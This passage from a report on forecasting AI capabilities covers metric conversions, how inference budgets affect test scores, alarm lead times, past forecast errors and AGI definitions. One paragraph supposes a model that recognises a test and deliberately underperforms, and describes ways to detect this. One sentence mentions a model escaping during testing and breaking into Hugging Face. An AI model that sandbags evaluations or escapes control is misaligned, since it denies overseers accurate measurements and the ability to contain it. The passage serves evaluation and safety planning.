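The three measures that agree rely mostly on mathematics and programming. Critics think the index is biased towards skills that reasoning models are trained in, and that bias could affect all three. Their statistical methods are also similar. Nguyen and Fithian describe the time-horizon method as item response theory with human working time added, and Epoch AI's index is also based on item response theory. The agreement between the three measures is therefore good evidence of a speed-up in mathematics and programming, but much weaker evidence of one in laboratory biology or persuasion.

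The agreement is also looser than it first appears. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress accelerated by 90 percent from April 2024 on the index, but by 40 percent from October 2024 on time horizons. If 5 index points always corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, the two percentages would be equal. Either the estimates are noisy or the conversion rate has changed, so a forecaster should refit the rate to recent models instead of relying on the one from the index's launch.

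The index also changes, because Epoch AI refits it when new results arrive. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in one edition but trailed it by 153.1 to 153.3 in a later one. A conversion fitted to one edition should use scores from that edition.

### When two measures of the same models diverge

Different units can lead to opposite conclusions even without measurement error. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) ask in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* whether developers on a fixed budget will catch up with companies whose spending grows exponentially. Both groups benefit from better chips and algorithms, but the companies with growing budgets improve faster.

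The answer depends on the unit. Suppose that a leading company's time horizon grows eightfold a year and a cheaper developer's grows fourfold, and that success falls with task length as in the earlier example of a 16-hour model:

| Year | Leading model's horizon | Cheaper model's horizon | Leading model's success on a 4-hour task | Cheaper model's success on a 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 4 hours | 77% | 50% |
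| 1 | 128 hours | 16 hours | 95% | 77% |
| 2 | 1,024 hours | 64 hours | 99% | 92% |

Over two years, the leading model's time horizon in hours grows from 4 times the trailing model's to 16 times. Its lead in success rate on 4-hour tasks shrinks from 27 percentage points to less than 8, while its lead on 64-hour tasks grows from 15 points to 42 and would shrink only later.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, if more compute never lowers the score. On a measure without a limit, the gap usually persists or grows. It closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

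They also show how a small change in one unit can be a large change in another. For tasks that one mistake ruins, like the 50-step task described earlier, the number of steps that a model with error rate ε per step can complete half the time is

50 percent horizon in steps = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε

Raising accuracy per step from 99 percent to 99.5 percent doubles the horizon from 69 steps to 138.

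The threshold determines which unit to convert to. If the danger is that a model can guide a novice through a particular laboratory procedure, the success rate on that procedure is the better unit. Cheap models will probably cross that threshold eventually, even if the leading models stay far ahead, so a safety team has to plan for models it doesn't control. If the danger comes from attacking more targets, or from outpacing defenders who are also improving, the size of the lead may continue to matter. Fogelson and colleagues' result concerns the long run and doesn't establish when cheap models will catch up. Companies could delay this considerably by keeping their better algorithms secret.

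### Why a test can understate what a model can do

All these conversions start from test scores, which depend on how much computing the testers allow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gave six models much more computing than usual. The models could also submit answers repeatedly, and the software summarised the earlier part of a long session so that the models could keep working.

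| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
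| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Scores rose little on the software benchmarks, partly because their usual budgets were already large. On a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so a well-funded attacker could score higher by using more.

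Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, solving harder problems and solving them more reliably. Scores measured at a small fixed budget can therefore understate progress. Suppose an old model scores 40 percent with a small budget and 42 percent with a large one, while its successor scores 45 and 60 percent. A forecaster who sees only the small-budget scores would report a gain of 5 points, but the gain with the large budget is 18 points.

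The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right. The second figure is the better guide for a cyberattack, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, whereas someone growing cells might wait days to learn whether an attempt succeeded. Both figures count a question as solved if any submission was correct, which overstates the benefit to a user who can't tell which answer to trust.

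Weak elicitation can delay a forecast date more than a small budget does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple software and 62.2 percent with the best public software. They forecast that models will reach 90 percent in January 2028 with the simple software, rather than in March 2026. That 22-month difference is almost three times the combined uncertainty in the simulated-attack example.

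If a model recognises the test and holds back, its score will understate its ability, even with more computing and better software. Suppose a model could complete 60 percent of the simulated attacks but deliberately fails a third of those. It scores 40 percent, and if scores rise by 20 points a year, the forecast will be a year late. If the model holds back only on dangerous tasks, its index score will stay accurate, and a forecaster may wrongly conclude that attacks require a higher index level than before. Testers can look for this by comparing results on obvious tests with results on the same tasks disguised as ordinary work. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps.

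A forecast should include the conditions of the test. For example, "half of the attacks" could become "half of the attacks in version 2 of the collection, with 50 million tokens per attack, a command line, feedback after each attempt, and the best software the testers can build in two weeks". McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing old and new models at the same budget. A safety team could use a low budget to forecast what an ordinary criminal can do and a high budget to forecast what a government can do. The forecast should also say how testers will check whether the model is failing on purpose. If it is, they should treat the score as a minimum.

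### How much data there is for conversions

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 selected models, 27 closed and 35 with open weights, and 144 dated events such as releases, test results and corrections. Training compute was available for 43 of the models and a METR time horizon for 26, but only seven had both. None of the open-weight models had a time horizon, and none of the closed models released in 2026 had a compute figure. Anyone using this record to convert training compute into a time horizon in hours would have to fit the curve to those seven models.

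The evidence also comes from few sources. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73 percent), and these can all share the same error because they come from one collection of tasks. Costa calculates that the full set of results is as concentrated as if it came from fewer than two equally large sources.

Replacing a test with a new version requires a conversion too. METR's update of its task collection in early 2026 added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons* reported that METR now estimated much faster progress. Costa compared seven models measured on both versions and found that one doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to 1.2 doublings on the new one (95 percent interval 1.02 to 1.39). A time horizon that doubled every seven months on the old version would double about every six months on the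 new one with the same models. The new version may be more accurate, but a forecaster who joins old and new results without converting them will mistake part of the revision's effect for faster progress.

Seven models are too few to measure such a conversion well. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 percent change in scale would take about 23 to 31 models tested on both versions. He recommends choosing these models from different developers and across the whole range of scores.

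Costa chose the models partly for the analysis he had planned, so the audit's percentages don't describe all AI systems. He also used only public records, and a developer that knows its training compute and runs its own tests can fit conversions that outsiders can't.

Costa asks forecasters to publish the evidence behind a conversion along with the date it produces. This evidence includes which models have both measurements, how the forecaster handled missing measurements and linked test versions, and which results share a source. He also asks them to commit in advance to a plan for checking the method against later results. A safety team that receives only a date should ask how many models the conversion is based on, because a date based on seven models needs a much wider margin than one based on thirty.

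## Writing a forecast that can be checked in time

Nobody can show that a forecast of a single date is wrong until that date arrives, and by then models may have crossed the threshold. A safety team needs a forecast it can check while there is still time to act. Whether it can do so depends largely on the details the forecaster specifies in the question.

### Repairing a vague forecast

Suppose a health agency has to decide when to start replacing old hospital software that AI could attack, and the work will take ten months. An adviser writes, "AI will probably be able to hack hospitals by itself around 2028." The adviser doesn't specify which models count, how well defended the hospitals are, how often an attack has to succeed or who will check the forecast. "Probably" could mean 55 percent or 90 percent, and "around 2028" covers at least three years.

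A repaired version might look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Decision | When to start replacing old hospital software, which takes ten months |
| Unit and version | Share of 60 simulated hospital attacks completed, version 2 of the collection |
| Level | 50 percent |
| Test conditions | One attempt per attack, 50 million tokens, a command line, and the best software the testers can build in two weeks |
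| Models | Any model the testers can get, released or not |
| Who measures | A named outside laboratory, which publishes within 30 days |
| Fallback | If the laboratory retires version 2, it tests at least 25 models on both versions and converts the level. If it can't, three named judges decide |
| Missing results | If nobody has tested the leading models, the question stays open and does not count as "no" |
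| Probabilities | 10 percent by the end of June 2027, 35 percent by December 2027, 70 percent by December 2028 |

The probabilities matter as much as the definitions. If the chance rises steadily between the listed dates, it passes 50 percent in about June 2028. An agency that heard only that date would start ten months earlier, in August 2027. But even if it started in December 2026, it would finish in October 2027, and the chance that models will reach the level by then is 27 percent. If finishing late is ten times as bad as starting too early, the agency should start once that chance exceeds about 9 percent (1 in 11), so it should start now.

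Forecasters often leave out the fallback, and some questions have gone unanswered as a result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people run by the forecasting project AI Digest. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion, but it never got an answer because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Open Philanthropy (2023) found that 69 of 111 older AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, although some of the others may not have been due by then.

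The starting value also needs a date and a source. The same survey gave 35 percent as the best score so far on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the organisers didn't know that the US government's AI testing institute had already measured 45 percent. The median forecast ended up further below the result on Cybench than on any other benchmark in the survey.

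Even a plain description can be ambiguous. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that by December AI would probably play a game such as Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May after months of play, and Claude Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours. The prediction came true in May if finishing a game is enough, but in June at the earliest if speed also counts.

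### How early the alarm must sound

The warning a team needs is the sum of four periods:

lead time needed = time to respond + time to measure + delay before the testers get the model + margin for error

Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 160 hours. Building safeguards takes 4 months and the test takes half a month. Outside testers get the model 2 months after the developer finishes it, and the team allows 1.5 months for error. The total is 8 months. If horizons double every 4 months, they will double twice in that time, so the alarm has to sound at a quarter of the threshold, or 40 hours. In general,

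alarm level = threshold × 2^(−*L*/*d*)

where *L* is the lead time needed and *d* is the doubling time, both in months. For a quantity that rises by a steady amount *r* each month, the alarm level is the threshold minus *r* × *L*.

The delay before outsiders get the model matters only if the model can do harm during that time. A model that is dangerous only when the public can use it does no harm before its release, but one that escapes during testing, like the model that broke into Hugging Face, can do harm months before any outsider tests it.

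The sum should also include the interval between tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. In the example, yearly testing could add as much as 12 months, or three more doublings, so the alarm would have to be set at 5 hours instead of 40.

The next table repeats the sum for three units. The safeguards take 4 months in each case, and the other figures are illustrative.

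| | Loss, read by the developer | Time horizon, tested by outsiders | Uplift trial, run by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months to respond | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Months to measure | 0 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Months until testers get the model | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Margin in months | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Months of training still to come | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lead time needed | 6 months | 11.5 months | 17 months |
| Threshold | 0.70 | 160 hours | Success rate doubles |
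| Assumed pace | Falls 0.013 a month | Doubles every 4 months | Excess over 1 doubles every 12 months |
| Alarm level | 0.78 | 22 hours | Success rate rises 1.37 times |

Measuring loss gives the developer two extra months because it still has to refine the model after pretraining. Outsiders didn't learn GPT-4's loss until 44 months after its release, and no choice of alarm level could make up for a delay that long.

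The horizon column has a larger margin than the first example, to allow for the possible 2.3-fold error in human task times. ErnestScribbler also found that METR's confidence intervals should be 14 percent wider to include the uncertainty in those times. The larger margin lowers the alarm from 40 hours to 22. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks that take people about 40 hours, so a team with this threshold should already be building its safeguards.

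The table lists eight months for the uplift trial because Active Site needed eight weeks of laboratory sessions and published six months after the last one. The trial's alarm level, a 1.37-fold rise, is also hard to detect. If 10 percent of people succeed without the model, a trial would need nearly 1,200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise. A team that cares about uplift therefore needs a faster measure for its alarm, such as a benchmark.

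### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasters have underestimated AI for years. In a contest that the statistician Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021, they expected the best model to solve about 13 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The best model by then solved about 50 percent.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

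The table combines some of these forecasts with others from 2025 and 2026. The time-horizon forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May.

| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | AI Digest survey | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
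| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Cybench | AI Digest survey | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| 80 percent time horizon | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Epoch AI's index | Cotra | 169 by end of 2026 | 174 in November 2026 |
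| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | AI Digest survey | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The unit can't explain all of the forecast error, because one of the two FrontierMath forecasts in the table was almost exactly right and the other was far too low. The AI Digest respondents were mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Todd was also more optimistic than most of the panel that answered the later question. Todd explains the error by saying that nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts therefore often fell halfway between that trend and the slower one, but progress stayed on the faster trend.

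The time-horizon forecast appears to contain the same error. When the survey opened, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The forecast of 3.4 hours by December implies 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or about seven months per doubling. That is the pace METR originally reported, but models had been improving faster for about two years. A doubling time of four months would have given a forecast of 6.4 hours, close to the 6 hours Todd predicted. METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

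Cotra made a milder version of this mistake in January by forecasting 24 hours, which looked too low within two months. The 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case the recent pace was faster. Doubling every four months from January would have given about 35 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains that Cotra trusted the new result despite its wide confidence interval because Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours in METR's collection at least some of the time.

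Converting errors to months of progress makes different units comparable. Cotra's index forecast was 169, but the index had already reached 174 with weeks of the year left, so the forecast was low by about four months of progress. The time-horizon forecast was 24 hours. If the best horizon is now about 40 hours, that forecast was low by 0.7 doublings, or about three months. The two errors are therefore similar in size, although the raw numbers make the time-horizon error look much larger. The comparison is rough because the 40-hour figure comes from a newer kind of task.

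Fast trends can also end, so a forecaster can't simply choose the fastest one. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing power. The latest reported doubling time, 3.6 months, still amounts to tenfold growth a year. A forecaster who is unsure should give each trend a probability and publish the resulting range, because actual growth may not follow a midpoint between two trends.

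Measuring progress in percentage points contributed to some errors. Todd treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark as equal to one from 10 to 12. On the S-shaped curve behind Epoch AI's index, the rise from 2 to 4 is nearly as large as one from 10 to 20. Forecasters who work in percentage points will therefore expect too little progress on a new benchmark where models still score close to zero.

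Much of the error in the revenue forecast came from the starting value. The AI Digest survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August figure for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the stated baseline. The same growth from the correct baseline would have given about $22 billion, which closes half of the gap between forecast and actual revenue in proportional terms. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold rather than 3.4-fold.

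Forecasters did worst on a milestone that had no trend. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those in September 2026. Todd had put the chance at 7 percent by December 2027, partly because of an expected gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

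These results come mostly from one period of fast progress, when anyone who always predicted fast progress would look skilled. The misses also share causes, so eight of them are much weaker evidence than eight independent errors. The record may not carry over to other subjects either. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that successful AI forecasters have done much better on capabilities than on politics, geopolitics and culture. A forecast that depends on a regulator's or company's decision may therefore need a wider range than one that depends on a measurement.

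### Scoring with the Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a forecaster's probabilities were from what happened:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × [(*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *o*ₙ)²]

Each *p* is a probability, and each *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The AI Digest survey provides a small real example, because three of its questions about OpenAI's risk levels resolved:

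| Would OpenAI raise its risk level? | Median probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.160 |
| Biological, chemical and similar weapons, to high | 30% | Yes | 0.490 |
| Autonomy, to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.123 |

The mean is 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time. Nearly two-thirds of the total error comes from the weapons question. Epoch AI attributes that error mainly to forecasters' doubts that models could give non-experts meaningful help. Three answers are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but they show where this group was most wrong about AI.

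Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If someone believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so reporting a higher or lower probability than *q* makes the expected score worse.

The score penalizes a missed danger and a false alarm equally, but a safety team considers a missed danger worse. The team shouldn't correct for this by asking forecasters to exaggerate the danger, because then it couldn't tell what they believe. It should collect honest probabilities and set a low threshold for acting, like the hospital agency's limit of 9 percent.

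### Milestones before the threshold

A forecast about a distant threshold can't be scored until the threshold arrives, but forecasts of nearer milestones can be checked sooner. Suppose a team expects horizons of 20 hours in December 2026, 40 in April 2027, 80 in August and 160, its threshold, in December. If models reach 40 hours in February, the latest doubling took two months instead of four. At that pace they will reach 160 hours in June, six months earlier than forecast. One early reading might be noise, but it is a good reason to test again immediately and to start any safeguard that takes longer than four months to build.

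The AI Futures Project included many dated figures in its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, so it could check the scenario's pace long before the most dramatic predictions came due. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July. But revenue grew faster than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. A single milestone would not have shown that progress was behind the scenario in some units and ahead in others.

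The project also revises its dates as evidence arrives. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of a shorter doubling time. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent time horizon that automated coding would require from three years of work to one. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at the new pace, so a reader has to know whether a revised date reflects faster progress or a lower requirement. By August, the group was also forecasting the date of automated coding from revenue and from how much AI speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does.

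Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how to deal with a forecast that lacks milestones. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction about "powerful AI", but notes that a better definition and predictions for the period before would have helped. It then proposes a more precise definition, so that events could prove the forecast wrong, describes what progress up to 2027 would have to look like for the forecast to come true, and puts the chance that it does at about 6 percent.

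### End points that sound alike

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, much of which outsiders can't check. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent, even in their most aggressive forecast. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, surveyed in the spring, gave 2050 as their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

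| End point | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 (AI Futures Project) |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 (AI Futures Project) |
| AGI | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
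| High-level machine intelligence | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 (survey of AI researchers) |
| Full automation of labour | Machines can do all jobs, and employers have deployed them | Median 2116 (same survey) |

The last two rows show the effect of wording most clearly, because their dates come from the same survey. Adding deployment to the wording moved the median by 69 years. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, different phrasings of the same definition can also shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

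Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050, however, must reflect different beliefs about progress rather than different wording. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything should arrive no earlier than one that beats 90th-percentile professionals at most things, unless cost or public release delays the weaker one. Yet the AI Futures Project gives the harder milestone a substantial chance of arriving before 2028. Some of the gap also reflects the six months of evidence between the two forecasts.

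These dates also depend on conditions. The experts gave an 80 percent chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and the median date if it does is 2050. Together, these figures imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050, although this is rough because each is a median across many people. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the group itself is calling for one. If companies follow its advice, no one will be able to score the forecast, so the group should specify how large a slowdown would void it.

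A question that depends on a panel's opinion needs especially careful reporting, because predicting what other people will say is different from stating one's own view. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report covered by its *Introducing LEAP* after a reader pointed out an error involving this distinction.

Even a numerical definition may be impossible to test. Cotra defined nearly full automation of AI research as the point at which firing all of the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25 percent. No company will run that experiment, but forecasters can attach observable milestones to the end point, such as how much progress AI agents make in a month on a fixed set of research problems without human help.

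### When outsiders can't test the strongest models

All of these rules depend on someone being able to test the right model. METR publishes time horizons only for public models and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. So a forecast about "the longest published horizon" will resolve late, or resolve "no" even though a company is already using a stronger model internally.

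A forecaster can partly correct for this by writing one forecast for public models and another for all models, and stating the estimated lag between them. If internal models are three months ahead and horizons double every four months, internal horizons will be 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as long as public ones. A public horizon of 40 hours would then suggest an internal horizon of about 67 hours at the leading company. The lag is uncertain, and it could grow if companies release fewer of their strongest models.

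Only people with access can resolve the forecast for all models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that companies use a standard format to monitor AI's role in their own research. According to the paper, individual companies will probably be reluctant to share the results because of competition and possible regulation, so sharing may require an industry agreement or help from governments.

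A company could give an outside evaluator its internal test results every month under confidentiality. The evaluator would announce at once if a model had passed the alarm level, and publish the results a year later. The public would get the warning in time to act, and forecasters would get the data they need to score their predictions. Until such an arrangement exists, a safety team outside the company should add the estimated lag to its lead-time sum, and should not treat the lack of a published result as evidence that no model has reached the threshold.
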